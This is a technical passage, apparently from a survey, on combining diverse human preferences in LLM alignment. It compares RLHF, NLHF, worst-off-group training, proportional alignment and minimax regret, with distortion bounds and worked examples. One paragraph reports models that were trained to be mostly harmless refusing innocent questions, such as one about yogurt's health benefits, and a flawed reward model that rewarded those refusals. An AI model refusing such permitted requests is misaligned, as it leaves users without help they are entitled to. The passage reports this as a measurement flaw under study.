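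With perfectly reliable choices and all pairs sampled equally often, the Borda scores in the running example are 60% for A, 53% for B, 47% for C and 40% for D, so RLHF without a KL penalty selects A. At β = 5, the scores are in the last column of the table above, and RLHF without a KL penalty selects B. The preference game gives the same answer in both cases.

The fitted model gets the averages right but not the individual comparisons. In a single Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C 69% of the time. In the running example with reliable choices, A beats C only 60% of the time, because the same 60% of users form the majority in every comparison. The best fit predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, C 60% of the time and D 65% of the time.

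*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, that pooled RLHF differs from the average of individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on the variance of preferences. In the running example, B's average utility is 0.12 higher than D's. If every user had that same preference at β = 5, B would win 65% of the time. Because users' preferences vary, it wins 60%.

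The Borda score also depends on which rivals the developer samples. Suppose choices are reliable and the sample includes a fifth, poor response E, worth 0.4 to M and 0.1 to N. M ranks E last, and N ranks it just above A. A still wins 60% of comparisons against every rival. B wins 40% against A, 60% against C and D, and 100% against E, for an average of 65%. RLHF now selects B, while the preference game still selects A.

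In this case the change happens to raise average utility, since N's ranking of E between B and A suggests that N cares about the difference. But a fifth response worth 0.95 to M and 0.1 to N would have increased A's lead over B instead. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score tends to favor broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones. The standard criticism of the score is that it rewards bland responses.

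Many developers also replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this makes the ranking follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats, regardless of the margin. In the example with E, A beats four rivals and B only three, so using majority choices would switch the selection back to A. It would also discard the information about intensity in noisy votes.

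### Winning against a fixed opponent

A developer could also train the policy to win as often as possible against one fixed opponent, such as the previous version of the model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that an evaluation based only on comparison data should score a response higher if people prefer it more often, and should weight prompts, responses and competing responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate against some opponent meets these requirements, possibly with each win probability first passed through an increasing function. RLHF fits this description, with the log odds as the function, if one Bradley-Terry model holds for everybody.

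In that case the choice of opponent doesn't matter, since the same policy has the highest win rate against all of them. When users disagree, it can matter a great deal. If choices are reliable and the opponent always answers D, then A, B and C all win 60% of the time, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. If the opponent always answers E, then B, C and D win every time, and A comes last of the four. At β = 5, C wins 59.5% of the time against D and A wins 58.5%, even though A beats C head to head. The preference game avoids this dependence by letting the opponent choose the strongest reply.

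*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which the game and RLHF have the same solution. The payoff must be the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the policy's own response and one that depends only on the opponent's. If choice probabilities increased linearly with the difference in utility, this condition would hold, and average utility, the Borda score, the win rate against any fixed opponent and the game would all favor the same response. The running example is close to this at β = 5, where B's win rate is 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points higher than A's, whichever response the opponent gives.

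In practice, the choice of objective may matter less than whether training succeeds. Zhang and Ranganath found that methods that directly maximize a win rate did worse than their theory suggests because they are hard to optimize. Optimization success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### How much average utility the preference game can lose

Comparisons don't determine average utility, so a method that relies on them may fall short of the best achievable average. Gölz and colleagues measure this shortfall by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the user population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the best average. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same β,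 and that the number of comparisons is unlimited.

Their bound for NLHF follows from a single inequality. Let u and v be one user's utilities for two responses, and let σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) be the logistic function. The user's margin for the first response is 2σ(β(u − v)) − 1. This is a curved function of the utilities, and we need a straight-line bound, because averages of straight-line expressions depend only on average utilities. The bound is

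2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(Lu − ℓv), with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

L is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. So ℓ is never larger than L. At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099.

Brodkey and colleagues prove the inequality in two cases.

- If u is at least v, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the margin is at most 2βL(u − v). Replacing L with the smaller ℓ in front of v can only raise this, which gives the bound.
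- If u is less than v, the user prefers the second response by at least 2βℓ(v − u), because the curve lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. The margin for the first response is therefore at most 2βℓ(u − v), and replacing ℓ with the larger L in front of u gives the bound.

Now let π be the equilibrium policy of the preference game and π* the policy with the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy has a margin of at least zero against every policy the opponent may use, and π* is one of them. Averaging the inequality over all users and over the responses the two policies draw gives

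0 ≤ 2β(L · average utility of π − ℓ · average utility of π*).

The average utility of π* is therefore at most L/ℓ times that of π, and

L/ℓ = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | How often a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Guaranteed share of the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

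Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, at which a user prefers the worst possible response to the best one in 1% of comparisons. The distortion is then about 2.34, which they call reasonable for a worst case, though it means that more than half of the achievable average satisfaction could be lost.

Typical losses should be much smaller. In the running example at β = 5, the bound guarantees an average of at least 0.24, but the game achieves 0.62, the best possible average. The inequality is very loose when a user likes both responses. For a member of M choosing between A and B, the margin for A is 0.24, but the bound allows up to 1.61, even though no margin can exceed 1.

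Brodkey and colleagues derive a second bound that is better when users largely agree. If each user got their own favorite response, the average utility in the running example would be 0.80, which is 0.18 more than B provides. The equilibrium policy loses at most L/ℓ − 1 times this gap, or about 0.28 at β = 5, so the guarantee rises from 0.24 to 0.34. If all users had the same favorite, the gap would be zero and the equilibrium policy would lose nothing.

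The proof of the first bound also works when the policy must stay within a set KL divergence of the reference policy. Both π and π* must then satisfy this limit, so the method is compared only with policies it was allowed to choose. If a KL penalty replaces the limit, NLHF is guaranteed the same share of the best average satisfaction among policies no further from the reference than its own. This guarantee is of little use if the penalty is so strong, or the reference so lopsided, that every policy within that distance has low average satisfaction.

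The assumption of unlimited data is a bigger problem for language models. The error term that Gölz and colleagues give for finite data grows as the probability of sampling the rarest response shrinks. With 10,000 equally likely responses, the error becomes small only with well over 100 million comparisons for a single prompt. Brodkey and colleagues reduce the number needed by always including a response that the current policy would give, so it grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. Real systems instead rely on a preference model that generalizes from few comparisons to many, and the distortion bounds don't cover that model's errors.

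Distortion is a worst case over populations, so choosing the method with the lowest distortion is a precaution against an unfavorable population of users. A method with higher distortion may well do better on the model's actual users. Distortion also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If everyone valued even the worst response at 0.5, no method could lose more than half of the best average utility, whatever the value of β.

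### Why no method can guarantee more

Gölz and colleagues also prove that no other method can improve on the bound if each person answers only one comparison. Their proof constructs populations that a developer can't tell apart. Each population compares a large number of responses, one of which is special. A minority values the special response at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values the special response at 0 and all others at a small amount, such as 0.1. At β = 5, if the minority makes up 19.9% of users, its strong preference balances the majority's weak one, and each response in any comparison has a 50% chance of being chosen.

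The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and every other response has 0.080. The data are the same whichever response is special, so a developer can only guess, and with many responses the guess is almost always wrong. The ratio of the two averages is 2.48. As the majority's utility shrinks from 0.1 toward zero, with the minority's size adjusted to keep the balance, the ratio approaches 2.53, the distortion of NLHF at β = 5.

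The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its margin is only about four times as large. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, and neither does knowing β.

If each person answers two or more comparisons, a clever enough method might find the special response from patterns in individual answers. The lower bound then applies only to methods that rarely select a response that loses to every other response. RLHF and NLHF are both such methods, so collecting more answers per person doesn't improve their worst case.

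### The bounds for RLHF

Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the factor for NLHF. This bound is 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10. The proof has to use the inequality twice because RLHF compares its choice and the best response only with sampled rivals, not directly with each other. Gölz and colleagues also show that for large β the distortion of RLHF is at least about β, twice that of NLHF.

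These results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, LMArena's predecessor, which ranked models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to all votes. For large β, another model on the list could therefore give the average user about β times as much satisfaction as the top-ranked model.

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. A version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with concrete numbers shows why. It has three responses and two groups, and β is again 5.

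| Response | Utility for 97% of users | Utility for 3% of users |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 0 |

Response z is clearly the best, but suppose the reference policy almost never produces it and splits its probability evenly between x and y. The KL limit is log 2, just enough to move all the probability to x or all of it to y. The best available policy then always answers x, which has an average utility of 0.194, compared with 0.03 for y. In a direct comparison, 71% of the choices favor x over y.

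Now suppose that z appears in the comparison data 150 times as often as x or y. The scores of x and y then depend almost entirely on how often they beat z. y beats z 3.6% of the time and x only 3.2%, because the few people who like y like it very much. RLHF therefore scores y higher and answers y, which reduces the average utility by a factor of 6.5. NLHF uses the direct comparison between x and y and answers x.

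If the developer samples the two responses in each comparison jointly rather than independently, the distortion of RLHF may be unbounded, even at a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena because it showed new and highly ranked models more often than others. The bound for NLHF holds however the developer samples the pairs.

### The 2026 revision

The construction with x, y and z depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the model being trained, which almost never gives the response that makes up most of the data. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the data come from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the exponential growth comes from this mismatch and isn't inherent in RLHF.

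Oko and colleagues keep the individual Bradley-Terry user models and the distortion measure, but they analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off scores outside a fixed range. They also measure the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy differently, using an upper bound B on the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability in the data to its probability under the policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several ranges of KL penalty strength. In a range they consider representative, distortion grows like β times B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the data come from the reference policy, it grows only like β, which is the best possible growth rate for any method.

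The example with x, y and z shows why the logarithm of the ratio matters. The factor of 6.5 applies when the reference practically never produces z. If the reference produces z once in a million times, RLHF can raise that probability to about 7% within the KL limit, and it uses most of the limit to do so because z has by far the highest score. The resulting average utility is about 0.17, compared with about 0.21 for the best policy within the limit, so the loss is only a factor of 1.2. Even if the reference produces z once in 10^100 times, the factor is about 3.7. Such tiny probabilities are normal for one particular long text, but not for a kind of answer that can be worded in many ways. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

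| Setting | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of NLHF for large β |
|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | Between about β and order β² | About β/2 |
| KL limit, any mismatch between data and reference | Can grow exponentially in β | About β/2 |
| Clipped rewards, mismatch of at most B | Order βB in the representative range | About β/2 |
| Clipped rewards, data from the reference policy | Order β | About β/2 |
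| Responses sampled as correlated pairs | No bound | About β/2 |

NLHF still has the better guarantee in every row, but the size of its advantage now depends on how the developer collects data. When the data compares the reference policy's own responses, the advantage is at most a constant factor. The older lower bound of about β for RLHF without clipping also holds in that case, so the factor is at least two for large β. With data from other models, or from much older versions of the same model, the advantage can be larger. The revision doesn't obviously help with correlated pairs, because B compares the probabilities of single responses.

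If a developer already uses RLHF and wants high average satisfaction, collecting fresh comparisons from the model about to be trained is probably a more useful precaution than switching to NLHF. The case for NLHF is stronger when the developer has to reuse old data and can't measure the mismatch between that data and the model. However, NLHF's bound applies to the exact equilibrium, which training may not reach.

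### Asking each person more than once

Repeated comparisons can solve this problem. If the same person compares the same two responses many times, the frequency of each choice shows how much more they value one than the other. At β = 5, a member of N who picks B over A 73% of the time values B more by 0.2, and a member of M who picks A 62% of the time values A more by 0.1. With enough repetitions for every pair, a developer could work out everyone's utilities up to a constant and choose the response with the highest average. If β is unknown but the same for everyone, the relative sizes of the differences are still correct, which is enough to identify that response. The approach fails only if people always pick the response they value more, because the frequencies then don't depend on how much more they value it.

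Nobody will answer the same question hundreds of times, but far fewer answers may be enough. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that two comparisons per person can identify the distribution of user types if utilities depend in a simple way on known features of the responses. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can have a similar effect. The time someone takes to choose also gives some information about how strongly they prefer their choice, and a developer can record it at no extra cost.

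*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even minimal information about users substantially improves methods like DPO. If every type of user gives feedback on each item, a suitable training objective finds the policy with the highest average utility, given unlimited data. But no objective of this kind can also use limited data efficiently, so a developer has to give up either that guarantee or data efficiency.

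## Raising the satisfaction of the worst-off group

Response B has the highest average utility in the running example, but members of group N get only 0.2 from it. The worst-off-group criterion scores each response by the utility of the group that does worse, which is 0 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.35 for C and 0.5 for D. D therefore scores highest, and no lottery can beat it because no response gives N more than 0.5.

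A developer who knew the utilities could solve a linear program, as in the preference game. The developer would choose the probability of each response to make a number t as large as possible while keeping every group's utility at or above t. The solution is sometimes a lottery over responses. For example, if N valued D at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the best policy would answer D 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and both groups would get 0.62.

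### The training loop

With one reward model per group, the MaxMin-RLHF method of Chakraborty and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. The current policy responds to a batch of prompts, and every group's reward model scores the responses.
2. The algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score.
3. It updates the policy to raise that group's score, subject to the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the policy starts at A in the running example. N is worse off, so training shifts probability toward D. N's utility never exceeds M's, because N's can't rise above 0.5 and M's can't fall below it. The loop therefore trains only on N's rewards. If N valued D at 0.8, the two groups' utilities would eventually become equal, and the loop would then alternate between their rewards.

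Developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with an expectation-maximization algorithm. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns every user to the model under which that user's choices are most probable, refits each model to its own users' choices, and repeats until it converges. This requires several choices per person. If one model gives each of a user's ten choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the ten choices together are about six times as probable under the first model. With a single choice, the ratio would be only 1.2.

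The second step of the loop compares scores from models that were fitted separately, and fitting models to comparisons doesn't give them a common zero. A simple fix is to shift each group's scores to average zero over the four responses. In the running example, this changes the best policy from D to a lottery that answers C 58% of the time and B 42%. The shift assumes that both groups are equally well off with an average response. A developer could easily mistake this moral judgment for a technical detail.

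The scale can also mislead, because fitted scores grow with the reliability β of a group's choices. If N answered at β = 10 and M at β = 5, N would look better off than it is. The loop would then settle mostly on C, even with the correct zero.

### Tests with simulated users

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small model, to write movie reviews. In their data, 80% of users wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity. A sentiment classifier and the length of the responses determined these users' choices. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that training on a pooled reward can leave a minority's preference unmet, but the case is easy because a short, positive review satisfies both groups, and neither group in the data cared much about what the other wanted.

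The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023. GPT-4 simulated the users from written descriptions of their preferences and also judged the results. The clustering algorithm sorted all users correctly after four rounds, though simulated users of two distinct types are much easier to sort than real people. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the original model on P3, one of three datasets. The ratios compare the sizes of the two groups in the data for the single reward model.

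| Training | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.78 | 55.56 | 56.67 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 55.85 | 52.62 | 54.24 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 55.56 | 48.89 | 52.23 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 58.06 | 46.67 | 52.37 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 56.00 | 45.00 | 50.50 |

Compared with the single reward at 6:1, MaxMin-RLHF gains almost nine points for the minority and loses only 0.3 for the majority. However, its training data seem to have contained equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 row, where its lead is two to three points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of at least seven points. MaxMin-RLHF beat the 1:1 version for both groups on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 8 points, so the advantage may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

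The damage from pooling is clearer in the reward model itself. On another of the datasets, the model's accuracy for the second group fell from 70% at a ratio of 1:1 to 42% at 10:1, so it got the minority's preferences wrong more often than right.

### Adjusting weights instead of switching groups

MaxMin-RLHF uses only one group's rewards in each update. A gentler approach trains on every group but gives more weight to those that do badly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to DPO and similar methods. At each update, its algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential function of the group's loss, which measures how badly the policy predicts that group's choices. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and one's loss stays 0.2 above the other's, then with a step size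 of 0.1 the group with the higher loss has 7.4 times the other's weight after 100 updates.

They tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model. The weight moved toward the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before this stage of training. The highest loss for any country was lower than with ordinary training, and the lowest accuracy was higher. The prompt told the model which country's answer to predict, so the countries didn't have to share one answer. The test therefore shows that reweighting helps a model learn neglected preferences, but it doesn't show how to settle conflicts between different countries' preferences.

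In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways of combining groups' rewards: a plain average, the worst group's reward alone, and adaptive weights based on each group's recent scores. Under adaptive weighting, a group whose running score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. They trained three small models to match survey answers from different countries or from demographic groups in the United States. Training on the worst group alone usually produced a lower average score than adaptive weighting, and often a lower score for the worst group as well. In one exception, it raised the worst group's score from 0.285 to 0.294 but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434.

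A method aimed only at the worst group does worse for that group. Srewa and colleagues point out that it discards the other groups' rewards and may stall once the worst group improves. Where groups mostly agree, the model would also have learned something about the worst group from those discarded rewards. In one of their experiments, the adaptively trained Gemma model scored 0.861 on average and 0.843 for the worst-served country, so little conflict between groups remained.

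Other work extends the approach to several levels of uncertainty at once, as *TPO* (2026) does for diverse user populations.

### An adversary that chooses the trade-off

Groups can also be defined by the trade-off they want between objectives. One user may want mostly harmless answers and another mostly helpful ones, and a model can serve both if it is given the trade-off each wants. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) write the trade-off into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Their method, MAESTRO, trains one model to follow such instructions while an adversary chooses which trade-offs to train on.

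The adversary is a Dirichlet distribution over splits, which are sets of objective weights that add up to 1. It has one parameter per objective. With two objectives, the parameters (1, 1) make every split equally likely, (5, 5) make even splits more likely, and (0.5, 0.5) make lopsided splits more likely. In each round, the algorithm samples some splits, scores the model's responses to them, and shifts the parameters toward splits with low scores. It then trains the model on splits from the new distribution. An adversary restricted to the single worst split would jump from one split to another, and its score would not reflect progress on the rest. Lee and colleagues also score the adversary's samples by a smoothed rank within each batch, because the objective with the larger reward numbers would otherwise dominate the scores.

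They support the method with a lemma about averages. Suppose a hard region contains a share ε of all preferences, and one policy does better than another by Δ outside that region and worse by Δ inside it. The first policy's average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so an average objective prefers it whenever ε is below one half. In the running example, ε is 0.4, and response A gives M 0.5 more than D does and N 0.5 less, so A's average is higher by 0.1. The lemma correctly describes how an average objective sacrifices the smaller group, but it doesn't establish that this is wrong. Someone who thinks the gain to 60% of users justifies the loss to the other 40% can accept the lemma and still choose A over D.

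Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and scored it at eleven splits for each pair of objectives. Bone Soups, the strongest competing method on the two dialogue tasks, merges models trained for different trade-offs.

| Objectives | Worst split, MAESTRO | Worst split, Bone Soups | Average, MAESTRO | Average, Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 0.760 | 0.407 | 1.320 | 1.124 |
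| Humor and helpfulness | 1.084 | 0.665 | 1.505 | 1.232 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.282 | −0.184 | 0.604 | 0.645 |

On dialogue, MAESTRO raised both the worst score and the average. It also needed about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model for each split. On summaries it had no such advantage in scores. The two summary reward models ranked pairs of responses almost independently, so there was no much harder split for the adversary to find.

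These gains are evidence for better training, but only indirect evidence for the worst-off-group criterion. A group can score low because the model hasn't learned what the group wants, or because other groups want the opposite. In the first case, extra training helps that group and may do little harm to the others. MAESTRO gives each user their own trade-off, which mostly removes the conflict between groups, whereas M and N have to share one policy.

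### A group that is hard to please

When groups do conflict, the criterion can demand very large concessions. Moving through the running example from A to D, each step helps N and hurts M:

| Change | Gain for N | Loss for M |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B to C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C to D | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The criterion accepts all three steps. It would accept the last one even if N valued D at only 0.36, although M would then lose 0.25 for N to gain 0.01. D halves M's utility compared with A, and N gets only 0.5, the most any available response gives it. Group size doesn't affect the choice. If N made up 1% of users, the criterion would still pick D, with an average utility of 0.50, over A, with 0.99.

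A developer can recognize this problem during training when one group keeps nearly all the weight and its score stops rising while the other groups' scores keep falling. To confirm it, the developer can train a separate policy for the hard group alone. If that policy satisfies the group no better than the shared one does, the available responses are the limit, and weighting the group more heavily in the shared policy's training won't help. Minimax regret includes this check because it measures each group against its own best available policy.

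Chakraborty and colleagues intend the criterion to ignore group size, because they take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory. They also prove that a single pooled reward serves a group worse the smaller it is and the more its preferences differ from everyone else's. A rule that weighted groups by size would give such a group little protection. The best-known moral defense comes from John Rawls, who asks what people would choose if they didn't know which group they belonged to.

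Ramesh and colleagues concede that their objective "might be overly conservative" and could reduce average performance. They offer a setting that balances worst-case performance against average performance, but leave open how to tune it. They also say the method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

Lee and colleagues address the related worry that a worst-case adversary will focus on a single objective. In their experiments, prompts that asked for one objective scored much higher than prompts that asked for an even mix, so the adversary concentrated on the mixtures. This eases the worry for those objectives, but with different scores the adversary could still focus on one group. In the running example, N is the worst-off group under every policy except D, where the groups tie.

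### Small groups and noisy measurements

A group can also appear worst off because the developer has measured its satisfaction imprecisely. Suppose ten groups are equally satisfied, and the developer estimates each group's satisfaction with a standard error of 0.05. The lowest estimate will on average be about 0.08 too low, and which group it belongs to is down to chance. If the standard errors differ, the lowest estimate will most often belong to a group with a large standard error, which is typically a small group. Repeating the evaluation with new users exposes the problem, because a different group then comes last.

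Noise in people's choices causes a more persistent error in methods that compare losses. Suppose the members of one group split 99/1 on every comparison and the members of another split 60/40. A model that predicts these proportions exactly has an average loss of 0.06 on the first group and 0.67 on the second. The algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues would keep adding weight to the second group, although the model's predictions for that group could not improve. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss would remove this bias, but the developer would have to estimate that lowest loss.

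The reward model can also be systematically wrong. On one of their datasets, Lee and colleagues found that models asked to be mostly harmless refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model penalized them. The flaw affected every method they compared, so a worst-case objective did not prevent it. A high minimum score may mean only that the policy has learned to score well on a faulty measure for every group.

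### How the groups are drawn

The criterion's choice depends on how the developer groups users. Suppose there are two countries, and the developer groups users by country instead of by preference.

- If M makes up 60% of each country, both countries have the same average utilities as the whole population, and the criterion picks B.
- If the countries are equally large and M makes up 80% of one and 40% of the other, the second country is worse off. Its averages are 0.40 for A, 0.48 for B, 0.51 for C and 0.50 for D, so the criterion picks C.
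- If one country consists of M and the other of N, so that they hold 60% and 40% of users, it picks D.

Every user has the same preferences in all three cases. A broad category can hide an unhappy minority inside a satisfied group, and demographic categories seem likely to do this. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of model responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Agreement about toxicity within the gender, political and ethnic groups it compared was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

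The categories still carried some information. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's, by 0.035 on the scale Ali and colleagues used. Keeping all the individual ratings, instead of replacing them with the majority's, made a difference of 0.084. For toxicity, then, how a developer combined disagreeing ratings mattered more than whether the ratings came from men or women.

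Inferring groups from people's choices avoids relying on demographic categories, but the developer still has to choose how many groups to infer. Splitting a group can never raise the lowest group average, because at least one part will have an average no higher than the whole group's. If the splitting continues until each user is a separate group, the policy is chosen to suit whoever is hardest to please. The developer should therefore fix the groups before seeing which policy they lead to, then check whether a few other reasonable divisions lead to the same one.

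### Giving each favorite a share of the responses

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose population-proportional alignment in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. This criterion protects minorities without requiring utilities or group labels. It groups people by their favorite response and requires the policy to give each response a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first. At α = 1, the policy in the running example answers A 60% of the time and D 40%.

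This gives N a utility of 0.2 and M a utility of 0.8. N does better than under A but much worse than under D, and the minority can't dictate the outcome. But B gives N the same 0.2 and gives M 0.9. The proportional policy misses this compromise because it counts only first choices, a limit that Kim and colleagues acknowledge and hope to remove in later work.

Win rates set an upper limit on how many people rank a response first, though the exact number can't be calculated from them. Everyone who ranks A first votes for A in every comparison, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. In the running example with reliable choices, these limits are 60% for A and 40% for each of B, C and D. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to its limit, so A gets one third and the others get two ninths each. A and D then each get 56% of their proportional share.

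The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on win rates can guarantee more than 2/n of the proportional share for every population, where n is the number of responses, so with 100 responses the guarantee is at most 2% of that share. It may therefore make more sense to apply the criterion to a few kinds of answer than to individual texts.

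Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner, because that leaves no probability for the other favorites. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that shifts their method gradually from one principle to the other. They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, measuring the win rate against a movie picked at random. RLHF and NLHF won 78% and 77% of the time but gave at least one group's favorite no probability. The most proportional version of the new method won 60% of the time and gave every favorite at least 49% of its proportional share.

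The results for a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear. When the model had to name a color, there was a clear trade-off between proportionality and win rate. The most proportional version won 62% of comparisons with the original model, while DPO won 86% but gave some favorite colors almost no probability. On ordinary prompts, where users differed in the level of expertise they wanted, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point in win rate and hardly at all in proportionality. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from using another model to judge which group each response suited.

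The proportional method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under the worst-off-group criterion, a group can gain by appearing more dissatisfied than it is. If M claimed that D was worth nothing to it, the best policy for the reported utilities would answer C 56% of the time and D 44%, and M's true utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.64. Under the proportional method, a group that makes up 40% of users cannot raise its favorite's probability above 70%, whatever it reports. In the movie test, misreporting raised a favorite's probability by an average of 6 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under NLHF and less than 0.1 under one version of the proportional method.

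## Minimizing the largest regret

The worst-off-group criterion depends only on the utility each group gets, while minimax regret compares that utility with the most the group could have had.

Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, proposed the rule for a person who must act without knowing the state of the world. Abraham Wald had suggested choosing the act with the highest worst-case payoff. Savage instead subtracted each act's payoff in a state from the best payoff available in that state, and chose the act whose largest shortfall was smallest. We apply the rule to disagreement among users by replacing states with user groups. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1954) already has a chapter on a version for group decisions.

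Savage later called minimax rules "ill-founded" in the preface to the second edition, because he had come to think that statistical decisions should rest on a person's own probabilities. His objection concerns uncertainty, so it doesn't settle how to weigh one group's loss against another's when everyone's utilities are known.

### Regret in the running example

The best response for M is A, worth 1.0, and the best for N is D, worth 0.5. Subtracting gives the regrets:

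| Response | Regret of M | Regret of N | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The largest regret is smaller for C than for any other single response. A policy that answers B one third of the time and C two thirds of the time reduces it further. This policy gives M 0.80 and N 0.30, so both have a regret of 0.20. Mixing helps because N has the larger regret under B, while M has the larger regret under C.

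No lottery has a largest regret below 0.20. The average of the two groups' regrets is 0.20 for B and C and 0.25 for A and D, so it is at least 0.20 for every lottery. The larger of the two regrets is at least as large as their average, so it is also at least 0.20.

The mixture has an average utility of 0.60, compared with 0.62 for B. Its guarantee applies before the draw, though, so a member of N who asks once and gets B still has a regret of 0.30. If each prompt matters on its own, a developer may reasonably prefer to choose C every time.

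With more responses and groups, the developer can solve a linear program like the one for the worst-off-group criterion, with each group's best achievable utility as an extra input. For a language model, the developer must first train a separate policy for each group to find that utility, and can then run the MaxMin-RLHF loop with each group's shortfall in place of its score.

The groups' utility scales don't need a common zero here, but they still need a common unit. If N answered at β = 10 and M at β = 5, N's regrets would look twice as large as they should, and the best lottery would move to 91% C and 9% D.

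### Groups that no response satisfies

If N valued D at only 0.36, the worst-off-group criterion would still pick D. But N's highest value would then be 0.36, so its regret would be 0.16 from B and 0.01 from C, and minimax regret would switch to B. A third group that valued every response at 0.1 would have no regret from any of them, so it would not affect the minimax regret choice. Under the worst-off-group criterion, it would make B, C and D tie.

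Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that if one group's outcomes are much harder to predict than everyone else's, minimizing a statistical model's error on the worst group may amount to fitting that group alone. Suppose a model must predict one number θ for two groups. The first group's outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, and the second group's have mean 1 and variance 10. The expected squared errors are θ² + 1 and (θ − 1)² + 10. The second is larger for any θ below 5, so minimizing the larger error gives θ = 1, which ignores the first group. Subtracting each group's unavoidable error, 1 and 10, leaves regrets of θ² and (θ − 1)², and minimizing the larger regret gives θ = 0.5.

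Mo and colleagues' algorithm first fits the best model for each group and records its error. It then improves the shared model step by step. At each step, it weights the groups based on how much the shared model's error exceeds each group's recorded error and how far the groups pull the model in different directions. They prove that the algorithm converges quickly for smooth, strongly convex losses, a condition that neural networks don't meet.

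Calculating regret also requires estimating each group's own best result. A policy fitted to a small group's data usually scores better on those data than it would on new data, which inflates the group's estimated regret. Scoring both that policy and the shared policy on fresh data avoids this bias.

### A response that changes the choice without being chosen

The standard objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two responses can depend on a third. Add a new response E, worth 0.1 to M and 1.0 to N. (It has nothing to do with the poor response that had the same letter in the discussion of reward models.)

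| Response | Utility for M | Utility for N | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
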